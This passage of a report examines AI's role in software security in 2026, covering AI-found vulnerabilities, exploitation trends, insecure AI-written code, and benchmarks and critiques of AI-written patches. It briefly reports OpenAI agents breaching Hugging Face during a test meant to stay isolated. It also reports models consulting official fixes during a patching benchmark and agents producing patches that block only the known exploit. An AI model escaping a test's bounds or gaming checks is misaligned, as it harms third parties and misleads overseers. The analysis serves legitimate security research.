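Maintainers also received many reports that had skipped the outside check. Of the 5,087 reports they received, 3,225 came straight from Anthropic, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. An outside firm had checked the other 1,862, so more than two-thirds of the confirmed findings hadn't yet reached maintainers.

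By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings reported to them. In May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). Although the share doubled, the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The dashboard also counts patches that maintainers have released, which users may not have installed.

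Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard with its published ledger of individual findings and found that they didn't match (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). In September the dashboard had 421 patched findings and the ledger had 202. The ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. In 18 cases somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic has since removed many duplicates, which lowered three of its totals in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

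In Garrity's comparison of findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers might play down flaws in their own work, but they also know how people use it. It seems wise to treat claims of thousands of severe flaws as upper estimates until a maintainer has looked at the findings.

Even so, some of the confirmed flaws are very serious. One in wolfSSL, a library that other programs use for encryption, let an attacker forge a certificate proving the identity of any server. Another, in the messaging system Rocket.Chat, let anyone become an administrator without logging in. Both are mistakes in the logic for deciding whom to trust, not buffer overflows of the kind that fuzzers are good at finding.

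### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker needs an exploit, and many flaws never lead to one. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to turn them into attacks that could read and write a file on the target computer. After several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, it succeeded with two. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox and some other protections. The researchers concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and doubted that the gap would last. GPT-6 Astra has already narrowed it by finding and exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used programs.

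Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, built a system that separates flaws from exploits automatically. It works in three steps:

1. AI models study known vulnerabilities and write detectors, small programs that search source code for similar patterns. The detectors then run without an AI model, which keeps large scans cheap.
2. For each match, an AI agent writes a test that tries to show the flaw in isolation, for example by making an instrumented copy of the program crash.
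3. An agent then attacks a realistic installation of the software, while a separate program checks whether the attack worked. To check for unauthorised file reading, for instance, the checker puts a random secret in a protected file and accepts the attack only if the agent returns the secret.

The third step makes it very hard to mistake an AI model's plausible story for a real vulnerability. Despite its name, Antiproof isn't formal verification, because a failed attack doesn't prove that the software is safe.

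The researchers ran the system on 50 widely deployed open-source projects totaling 136 million lines of code. Of the detectors' 17,574 matches, 1,212 passed the second step and 510 passed the third, so about 3% of matches ended in a demonstrated attack. The researchers had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVEs when they wrote the paper. That number is low mostly because disclosure is slow, so it doesn't show that the other 498 attacks were false.

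The share of matches that led to demonstrated attacks varied widely between projects. In the FreeBSD operating system, 3,828 matches led to three demonstrated attacks, while in the web server Tomcat, 98 matches led to 32. Ranking the two by matches would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by attacks. Some of this difference may reflect how easily the system can set up a realistic test of each project, so even the number of attacks isn't a fair way to rank them.

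The researchers also tested Antiproof on 20 flaws that attackers had exploited in open-source software. They chose these from the 2025 and 2026 entries in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Antiproof detected all 20 with its best AI model. Of two conventional rule-based scanners, Semgrep detected 5 and CodeQL detected none. General-purpose AI coding agents, given 30 minutes for each project, detected between 8 and 12.

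This is some of the best evidence that AI checks find flaws that matter, because real attackers had chosen these flaws. But some of the models may have learned about them in training. The test also measured only whether a system reported each flaw, not how many false alarms it raised. Antiproof's developers had refined its detectors on collections of known flaws, so it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds.

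### Curl

Curl was a harder target for Mythos than almost any other project, because its developers had been acting on AI reports for months. The first good one came in August 2025 from Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Within weeks, two researchers using AI tools had sent over 400 suspected problems, as *A new breed of analyzers* recounts. The first list alone led to about 50 fixes. The rest of that list was false alarms and points the developers disagreed with or thought too minor to change. By May 2026, tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, and probably a dozen or more of the findings had become CVEs.

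Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Daniel Stenberg accepted for curl but never received it. Instead, someone who already had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent a report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

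In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that Mythos was not clearly better than its rivals and that the excitement about it had been "primarily marketing". He also concluded that AI tools in general find far more flaws than traditional code analysers, so a project that has never used one will probably find a huge number when it does, and until then attackers have an opportunity to exploit them.

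The second conclusion has much stronger support. AI scans led to hundreds of fixes in code that fuzzers and half a dozen conventional analysers had checked for years. The first rests on one scan, which Stenberg didn't run, and he acknowledges that rival tools had already removed the easier bugs from the code. A fair comparison would give each tool the same unscanned version of curl. The Mythos scan does show that an AI check may find little in code that AI has already checked, even with a model that had just found 271 bugs in Firefox.

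But curl had more flaws. By 12 June, 18 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had just spent a week on the code, apparently with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues, one of which the curl team had confirmed as a vulnerability by then. The release after the maintainers' July break from vulnerability reports came with ten CVEs. The next one, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, had announced.

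One of those 22 was only the third curl flaw since 2021 to be rated HIGH. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, the company's scanning service for open-source projects. When curl uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could interrupt the transfer so that curl kept using memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run its own code on the user's computer, though a crash is much more likely. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, Stenberg considers running code this way very hard in practice, because the upload must be about the right size and the memory layout must suit the attacker.

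This was a memory-safety flaw, and the May report had found none in curl. The flaw may have entered the code after May, or the earlier scan may have missed it.

In November, OSS Scanner sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The change suggested in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones. But Stenberg's verdict that the reports described real problems well and far too often called them vulnerabilities seems fair. He also complains that AI models find odd combinations of options that no real program would use.

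By November, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Up to May, curl had published only 188 CVEs in its entire history, including some from 2026. AISLE alone has found 35 of curl's CVEs, more than any other person or group. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language such as Rust would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities, or 17%, whereas a common claim is that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws. The other 67 were mistakes that a programmer could make in any language.

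Curl probably deserves more trust now than it did a year ago for people who install its updates, since most of the flaws found this year now have fixes. Someone still using last year's version is worse off.

It's less clear how far this applies to other software. Anthropic chose widely used open-source projects for its scans, and the Antiproof researchers chose 50 with a large effect on security. Obscure software has usually had less testing than famous projects, so it may well have more flaws for its size. Curl also has an experienced team that can sort 45 reports within days, while a project with one part-time maintainer might get the same list and fix nothing. There's even less public evidence about closed-source software, because outsiders mostly see only what the maker chooses to publish.

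### Have attackers used what AI finds?

Attackers are exploiting more flaws than before. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 (about 18 a month), against 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month). *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the increase as almost 100%, presumably against the same months of 2025.

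Google attributes this mostly to attackers turning publicly known flaws into exploits faster, not to a surge in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them. Attackers may be using AI tools to compare a program before and after a fix. If so, every fix that comes out of an AI check also makes updating more urgent.

Most of the new discoveries do not appear to have led to attacks. VulnCheck also found in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The share among all vulnerabilities has stayed at around 1.4%, according to Cornelißen. The difference is too small to mean much, especially as many of the AI-found flaws were new and attackers had had little time to use them. The 1% figure also covers only disclosed flaws.

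If the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total doubles, the number exploited also doubles. But that inference is shaky, because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number published without affecting the number exploited. Zero Day Clock warns against dividing one count by the other for this reason. It counts exploited flaws separately, combining CISA's catalogue with several others, and has 674 new listings for the first eight months of 2026. A catalogue may list a flaw long after attackers began using it, so the listing dates don't reliably show when exploitation began.

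The change in speed is more worrying. The average time that attackers took to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026). This average covers only the flaws that attackers exploit, which are a small minority. But nobody knows in advance which flaws those will be, and a company that installs updates once a month will often fix them too late. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore advises security teams to prioritize patches by evidence of exploitation, how exposed a system is and how much harm a break-in would do, rather than by severity scores alone.

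In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face during a security test that should have stayed isolated. This is the clearest public example of AI agents breaking into a real company. Bloomberg reported that the attack took hours, while a person would probably have needed weeks.

Ordinary attackers still often use very old flaws. Zero Day Clock publishes data from honeypots, decoy computers that record break-in attempts. In the first week of September 2026, attackers were still trying flaws in Citrix, Fortinet and PHPUnit software with CVE numbers from 2017 to 2019. The UK's NCSC likewise found that the AI-assisted attacks it saw this autumn exploited no new weaknesses. So far, then, a program that nobody has scanned with AI but that gets every fix promptly is probably safer than a thoroughly scanned one that is a year out of date.

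## Controlled tests of AI-written code and AI-written fixes

Nearly all the flaws in the last section were in code that people wrote. A buyer may also find products whose makers advertise that an AI wrote, reviewed or repaired the code. Experiments are a good way to judge how useful those claims are to a buyer, because researchers can give several models the same task and examine all the results with the same tools.

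### How often AI models write vulnerable code

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested seven AI models on 500 programming requests, 100 in each of five areas where programmers often make security mistakes. A typical request asks for a C function that reads n integers and returns them in newly allocated memory. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the security company Cobalt AI, ran their own scanner on the 3,500 resulting code samples. It flagged at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of them, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

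The scanner first looks for risky patterns, such as a multiplication that decides how much memory to reserve:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));   /* room for n integers of 4 bytes each */
```

For many of these matches, it then writes the condition for a failure as a formula and passes the formula to Z3, which searches for values that make it true. The danger here is the same kind of wrap-around as in `store_name`. If the computer multiplies in 32 bits, results start again from zero at 2³². Z3 can find n = 2³⁰ + 1, for which 4 × n is 2³² + 4. That wraps around to 4, so the code reserves room for one integer and then writes more than a billion.

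Z3 confirmed 1,055 findings in this way, so at most 30% of the samples contained a mathematically proven flaw. The other findings were based only on pattern matching.

Even the proofs don't show that the code would overflow in practice, because Z3 may choose any value for n, while the surrounding program might never let n go above a thousand. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most computers now do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the same n leads to a request for about 4 gigabytes, which is wasteful but doesn't overflow. Blain and Noiseux built test programs for seven findings and got six of them to fail. Two of the six were clear buffer overflows, but another was a request for too much memory. The 55.8% is therefore the share of samples that one company's scanner flagged, and the share that an attacker could exploit is probably much lower.

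The choice of requests matters too:

| Kind of code requested | Samples flagged |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Handling of user input | 56% |
| Passwords and logins | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

A team that needs only the last three kinds would see an average of about 42%. Most of the code in an ordinary program, such as code that lays out a page or calculates a discount, belongs to none of the five kinds. But a few bad functions are enough to make a large program insecure. If 2% of a program's 1,000 functions are security-critical, and 30% of those have a real flaw, it has six flaws.

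The models were also not the strongest available, even in April 2026. Each had one attempt at each request and could not run the code, whereas a modern AI agent usually tests and revises its work. It's hard to say how much this would improve security, since ordinary tests check that the code works and rarely try inputs as large as a billion integers. On a smaller set of 50 requests to five models, a reminder to write secure code lowered the flagged share only from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten samples.

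In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) reached a similar result with seven older tools and 81 requests for Python code. All seven tools wrote vulnerable code, and most of the flaws were of critical or high severity. But the method made the severity result almost inevitable, because the researchers gave each flaw the usual severity of its type, and 11 of the 12 types they looked for were critical or high. They took the requests from an existing collection written to invite these flaws. They also relied on GPT-4o to detect half of the types, including in code that GPT-4o had written.

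In one example, Gemini and IBM's watsonx were each asked for a web page that returns an image when a visitor gives its name. Gemini's code opened whatever file the visitor named, so a visitor could request files from other folders, such as the system's list of users. Watsonx used a library function that opens only files inside the image folder. A buyer who knew only that an AI had written the code couldn't tell whether it had this flaw.

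Evidence on later models is weak. *Aggregate benchmarks lie*, a personal post on a site for developers, describes a test of 700 functions from five Claude and Gemini models. The share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 49% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 73% for Gemini Pro. For database code, the share was 39% for Haiku and 61% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. If that result holds up, a more capable model may not write safer code unless someone asks it to check.

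### Would a person have done better?

Jones's claim that people may come to trust AI-generated code more than human-written code compares the two, so a flaw rate for AI alone can't settle it. Neither Blain and Noiseux nor the Carleton researchers gave their requests to human programmers, who might have done just as badly. Blain and Noiseux suspect that the models leave out the overflow check because most C code on the internet, which people wrote, leaves it out too.

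Morkonda and colleagues summarise three earlier studies that did include people, and their findings disagree. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in low-level C programming tasks. Asare and colleagues compared code written entirely by AI with code written by people and found about the same level of security, with small variations between types of flaw. Blain and Noiseux, however, describe the Sandoval study as finding more flaws among people who accepted the AI's suggestions without review.

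All three studies tested tools that are now several generations old. They give no good reason to prefer AI-generated code, and they don't show that today's AI writes worse code than people do. A fair test would give experienced programmers and current AI agents the same tasks, time and testing tools. Reviewers would then try to break into each program without knowing who wrote it. The test would also need to measure how carefully people check code before they use it, because Perry's participants felt more confident about their code when an AI had helped, even though it was less secure.

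### Why review tells a buyer more than authorship

Blain and Noiseux also took 89 samples with a proven flaw from an earlier set of 250 and asked the model that had written each one to review its security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own samples, while GPT-4o recognised 12 of its 18.

A model can often spot flaws in its own code when asked. This is a strong reason to care more about whether code has been checked than about who wrote it. AI writes both safe and unsafe code, so you can't judge a program's safety from the fact that an AI wrote it. If an AI has reviewed the code and somebody has fixed what it found, the code should have fewer flaws than before, whoever wrote it.

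How much fewer is uncertain, because the researchers gave the models only flawed code to review. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. To see why this matters, take 100 samples, of which 36 have a proven flaw, the same share as in the set of 250. The review catches 78.7% of the 36 and misses about 8. The value of a clean result then depends on how often the model also raises an alarm about the other 64:

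| Assumed false-alarm rate | Samples that pass the review | Share of those with a proven flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59 | 13% |
| 60% | 33 | 23% |
| 79% | 21 | 36% |

If the AI review raises few false alarms, passing it cuts the chance of a flaw from 36% to 13%. At a false-alarm rate of 79%, the samples that pass are no safer than the rest. The false-alarm rates in the table are invented, but false alarms are a real problem. In November, curl's maintainers rejected 40 of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. It would help if makers who advertise an AI review said what share of its reports were correct.

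Rule-based scanners found very little in this code. Blain and Noiseux write in their summary that six tools combined flagged 7.6% of the samples, but that figure comes from only two of them, Semgrep and Bandit, which flagged 19 of the 250. The other four ran on only part of the set. Together, the six tools caught 2 of the 90 samples with proven flaws, and both only because the code also contained a text-copying function that Semgrep flags as risky.

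This probably makes the scanners look worse than they are. CodeQL, for example, reports an overflow when it can trace a number back to something an attacker controls, and a short sample may not show where its numbers come from. Even so, a clean report from a conventional scanner is poor evidence that code has no such overflows.

AI reviewers also miss some flaws. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes an AI reviewer that judged flawed image-processing code to be secure. The code checks that an image's pixel format belongs to the expected colour model, which normally means that each pixel has the expected number of colour values. Later code relies on that number when it accesses memory. But the check has a special branch for a wildcard format that skips the comparison. The reviewer checked only the normal case, which was sound. A person could easily make the same mistake. A second review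 by a different model may help.

### Flaws that don't cause a crash

A model reviewing code can usually confirm a memory error by making the program crash, but many other flaws can't be confirmed this way. If a website lets any logged-in user reset anybody else's password, the program runs exactly as coded but breaks a rule that the developers had in mind and may never have written down. Programmers call this a logic flaw. Fuzzers are bad at finding logic flaws because they need an automatic way to recognise that something has gone wrong, called an oracle.

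Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, compares four ways of using AI models to find logic flaws. The researchers tested the methods on historical flaws and also looked for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the findings included flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Caliptra security component for chips, and eBPF, a part of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel. The Rust compiler is mostly written in Rust, a memory-safe language, but that didn't prevent the flaw.

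If the simplest methods are also the best, a small software maker can benefit from an AI check without building an elaborate search system. This conflicts somewhat with the Arizona State team's results, in which the count of Linux kernel flaws doubled after the team organised its search better. But the team was counting all kinds of flaws, many of which would have had a crash or another clear symptom to search for. A complicated system may help less when there's no reliable signal to feed back into it. Anthropic sells the models, so a test by somebody else would be welcome.

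### FLAWED: can AI repair what it finds?

Searching for flaws helps users only if someone fixes them, and human maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. The obvious answer is to have AI write the fixes. The best-known test of AI-written fixes is FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), which the password-manager company 1Password published in August.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, covers six serious vulnerabilities, one each in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini command-line tool. Each needed changes in several places. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training. The researchers expected AI to fix them successfully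 more than 67% of the time.

They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for 540 patches for each vulnerability. There were nine prompts, which differed in style, completeness and accuracy, and three ways of working. A model had to write the patch in one go, could revise it with the help of a validator, or could explore freely. The researchers ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 6,480 patches, and excluded 400 because the model had apparently looked up the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the rest:

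| What the patch did | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed it, but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left it unfixed, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The second row includes patches that rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, which keeps attackers out but may break the product for customers. Most of the patches in the last row failed to fix the original vulnerability. Only 4.5% of all patches were counted as adding a new one, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that examines the paper in detail.

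Many of the successful patches were also fragile. The Spring AI vulnerability let attackers send text to a component that evaluates it as a small program. A sound fix replaces that component with a restricted one. The models often left it in place and tried to neutralise dangerous characters before the text arrived, which works only until somebody finds one that the patch missed. 1Password found this kind of weakness in more than a third of the patches it had counted as fixing the vulnerability.

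Wrong information in the prompt made the results worse. When the prompt misstated the cause or the right approach, 15% of patches were clean fixes. With carefully checked guidance, 31% were, according to 1Password's page as updated in October. But TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, which covered the original release, gives 65% for proper guidance, and the updated page doesn't explain the difference. Bad guidance did harm in both versions, but it's unclear how much good guidance helps.

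### Trail of Bits replies

In September, Trail of Bits published a reply, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. It objects that two of the nine prompts, which account for 22% of the data, told the models to apply the wrong fix. In 36% of the trials, including some of those same ones, the model couldn't build or run the program. Few companies would have an engineer work under those conditions, so the average across all trials is probably not a fair measure of how well the models can patch software.

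The firm reanalyzed 1Password's published data using only the trials in which the model could run code and had not been told to do the wrong thing. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers supplied.

The two headline figures, 26% and 86%, differ for two reasons. Trail of Bits removed about half of the trials, which is fair if the question is how AI performs under sensible conditions. It also applied a much easier test. The 86% counts patches that stopped one particular attack, while the 26% counts patches that fixed the whole vulnerability and damaged nothing else. Trail of Bits says that blocking the exploit does not establish a complete repair. So the 86% can't replace the 26% as a success rate, and the share of complete, harmless fixes under good conditions probably lies between them.

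The firm also objects to the instructions, which told the models to stop once their patch defeated the supplied exploit, even though the graders then looked for other ways to reach the flaw. A model could therefore fail because it followed the instructions. This is a good criticism of the test, but a careless company might use the tool the same way, accepting a patch once it blocks the known exploit.

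The grading was also unreliable. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and disagreed on 36.8% of them. When human reviewers checked a sample, they agreed with a model's grade of its own patch 65.9% of the time across all five of the study's categories, and 87.7% of the time on the simpler question of whether the patch had fixed the original vulnerability.

Some of these errors made the AI look better than it was. The Linux developers' official fix contained a small mistake, which they corrected soon afterwards. The graders used the uncorrected version as their model answer, so they caught only 24 of the 248 AI patches that repeated the mistake. If they had caught the other 224, the share of patches with a new vulnerability could have been about 8% instead of 4.5%. For Chrome, the graders passed many patches that had moved the flaw to another part of the code.

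A more basic limit of the 26% average is that it depends on which six vulnerabilities were tested. Clean fixes ranged from 3% for one vulnerability to 60% for another, so a different six could easily have moved the average by ten or fifteen percentage points. Running thousands of trials on the same six doesn't reduce this uncertainty. 1Password has since conceded that its constraints may have held the tools back.

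Trail of Bits isn't neutral either. It writes AI patches for open-source projects through Patch the Planet, a joint programme with OpenAI, and the FLAWED paper criticised one of those patches. The firm accepts that criticism. Its objections to the test are mostly right, and they are easy to check against the published data.

### Blocking an exploit and removing a flaw

The `store_name` function from the beginning of this report shows how a patch can pass a test without solving the problem. Suppose the supplied exploit sends a name of 65,536 bytes, which makes the 16-bit variable `n` equal to 0. An AI agent notices that `n` is 0 when the program crashes, and changes the check to refuse empty names:

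```c
if (n > 0 && n <= 64)
    memcpy(name, input, len);
```

The patch stops the original exploit but doesn't fix the overflow. A name of 65,537 bytes makes `n` equal to 1, passes the check and overflows the buffer as before. The patch blocks only one of the 65 dangerous lengths from 65,536 to 65,600. It also rejects zero-length names, which looks sensible because an empty name is odd, but the original function accepted them. An attacker who reads the patch learns where to look and has to add only one byte to the name.

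Real AI patches contain this kind of mistake. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments, mruby's compiler stores each one separately. With 15 or more, it should pack them into an array. In one kind of statement, the compiler miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array.

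Mruby's developers corrected the count in the compiler. The AI agent added a check at the place where the program had crashed, to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, which occurred when a program changed part of a text string. A similar operation on arrays still caused the same memory error, because the agent had protected only one of several routines. And if the first argument was an array, the program passed the new check and continued with the wrong data.

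The researchers suspected that agents often repair the place where a program crashes, whatever the cause. On an older benchmark, they found that 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches changed a function that appeared in the crash report. When the developers' fix lay elsewhere, 64% of the patches that passed still changed a function in the report. On average, a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fix, so some of the high scores on older benchmarks probably come from agents recalling those fixes.

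PatchBench tries to remove both shortcuts. It has 213 tasks from 32 real projects, and in each the right fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the surroundings, so that an agent couldn't simply repeat a fix it had seen. They then tested 11 agents in three stages:

1. With only the supplied exploit as a test, the best three agents passed more than 97% of the tasks.
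2. When the researchers added other inputs that trigger the same flaw, the pass rate fell to between 75% and 82%.
3. When the program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs, it fell to roughly half.

All the agents failed on the same 67 tasks, and spending more on computing didn't help much. The researchers chose hard cases, so results for everyday flaws should be better. But the drop from 97% to about half is a good guide to how much testing with a single exploit can miss. It also suggests that much of the gap between 1Password's 26% and Trail of Bits' 86% exists because the two figures count different things.

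In the third stage, the researchers judged whether a patched program behaved correctly by comparing it with a version they had repaired themselves. A maintainer facing a new vulnerability has no such version and has to rely on the project's own tests, which can miss a lot. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

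AI agents are getting better at repairing vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares AI agents on the same 63 vulnerabilities from a US government competition. In 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of them, or about 52%. By early 2026, the best set-up repaired about 45, or 71%. People planted these vulnerabilities for the competition, so they may be easier to repair than the ones in PatchBench.

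### How often people get it wrong

Trail of Bits has data on human repairs because its engineers check how clients fix the problems they report. It looked at the first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities in 236 assessments between 2024 and 2026. In 283 cases, or 12.5%, the fix didn't fully solve the problem. These developers were working on their own software, had a detailed report and knew that an expert would check the result. The true failure rate may be higher, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal conversation and before the formal review.

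The gap between this 12.5% and 1Password's 53.9% doesn't show that AI is four times worse, because the clients' vulnerabilities weren't chosen for being hard, nobody gave the clients false instructions, and all of them could test their work. Some clients may also have used AI to write the fixes. The 12.5% does show that an unreviewed human patch isn't a safe standard either.

The fixes for a vulnerability in the web server freenginx are a small example of the same point. An AI agent, directed by a Trail of Bits engineer, wrote a patch that left one of three vulnerable paths open and introduced a new crash. The project's maintainer rejected it and wrote a different patch by hand, which closed all three paths but introduced the same crash.

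Patch the Planet is probably the closest thing to a test of AI repair as a careful organisation would use it. AI agents write the patches, engineers direct and check them, and each project's maintainers decide whether to accept them. Of the 186 submissions with a final decision by mid-September, maintainers had merged 126. They asked for a security-related change to 33 of those, about a quarter, before merging. Only four of the 60 rejections were explicitly for technical reasons. Many of the others were because somebody had fixed the problem in another way.

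Trail of Bits then examined about 33,500 later changes to these projects to see what its patches had broken. It found at least ten functional bugs and five lesser problems, but no exploitable vulnerability. The firm was checking its own work, and a new vulnerability might take longer to be discovered. Still, the record is much better than the FLAWED headline suggests. A large part of the difference is due to the people involved. If a quarter of the accepted patches needed a security-related change after an expert had checked them, a company that skips both reviews will ship many bad ones.

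### What the figures mean for automatic patching

Suppose a company lets an AI agent repair its software and automatically releases every patch that blocks the reported exploit. If the software's vulnerabilities were like those in PatchBench, the company would release about 97 of every 100 patches, and nearly half of those would be wrong. It would also mark all 97 vulnerabilities as fixed, which may be the worst part because nobody is likely to recheck them.

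A patch that blocks only the known exploit can still be useful for a few days. If attackers are already using that exploit, blocking it gives the company more time, and many attackers won't bother to write a new one. The company should treat the patch as temporary and keep the vulnerability on its list until somebody has found the cause. It also needs a quick way to withdraw the patch if it breaks something.

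The price of writing a patch is no longer much of an obstacle to lasting repairs. 1Password paid between $2 and $3 for each attempt, including automatic checks, so ten attempts cost about $25. For the easiest of the six vulnerabilities, each attempt has a 60% chance of producing a clean patch, so at least one of ten almost certainly will. For the hardest, at 3% per attempt, the chance is still about 26%. But the software's maker then has to work out which of the ten patches are clean, and the study's own graders often couldn't.

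The best use of AI is therefore to write candidate patches and to attack them. Before accepting a patch, a maintainer can have a different model look for other routes to the same flaw, test the patch with variants of the exploit, and compare the program's behaviour on harmless inputs before and after the change. 1Password says Anthropic gave it similar advice, which was to check patches by running them instead of only reading them and to keep human experts as the final reviewers for now. For some properties, a machine-checked proof could replace much of this testing because it covers every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

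## What formal verification can now cover, and at what cost

A few years ago, engineers had verified real programs, but these were small and each took specialists years. Trying to prove something about 123 existing libraries would have been unrealistic.

### What a proof used to cost

The usual example of formally verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Its developers spent about two person-years building it and another twenty proving it correct, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof has 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of code (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025). CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs faithfully, took about six person-years. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to the website of Dafny (2025), a programming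 language designed for verification.

If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, seL4's proof cost about $4 million, or $460 per line of C. At that rate, a proof of curl's 178,000 lines would cost about $80 million, which is more than almost any software maker would pay to avoid the bugs. The developers would also have to repair the proof whenever they changed the code.

### Why AI changes the cost

Most of that money was spent on finding proofs, not checking them. A small example from Lim and colleagues helps explain the difference. A library lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces and close it. The library stores the stream's length, `cap`, and the current position, `pos`, which starts at 0. When the program asks for `len` bytes, the library should copy either `len` bytes or the remaining `cap − pos` bytes, whichever is smaller, and then advance `pos` by that amount.

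Suppose we want to prove that no series of reads, however long, can go past the end of the stream. Trying every series is impossible. Instead, somebody has to think of a fact that stays true throughout, called an invariant. Here the invariant is that `pos` is never greater than `cap`, and checking it takes two steps:

- At the start, `pos` is 0, so it can't be greater than `cap`.
- If `pos` is at most `cap` before a read, the new position is at most `pos + (cap − pos)`, which is `cap`.

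This invariant is easy to guess, but in a real program an invariant may have to describe thousands of linked objects in memory and which part of the program is allowed to change each one. A specialist may try many before finding one that works. Checking the proof is still mechanical, because the proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

Kleppmann argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Galois similarly expects AI to automate the slowest and hardest part of verification, so that non-specialists can use verification too.

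Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, argues that AI writes code faster than people can read it, so human review can't remain the main safeguard. A proof checker can replace much of that review because it is small enough for experts to examine, and anyone who distrusts it can write another and run the same proof through both.

According to slides from a June talk (Lean, 2026), Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying code written in its engineers' usual style. When they add optimisations for particular processors, they adapt the proofs to match. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

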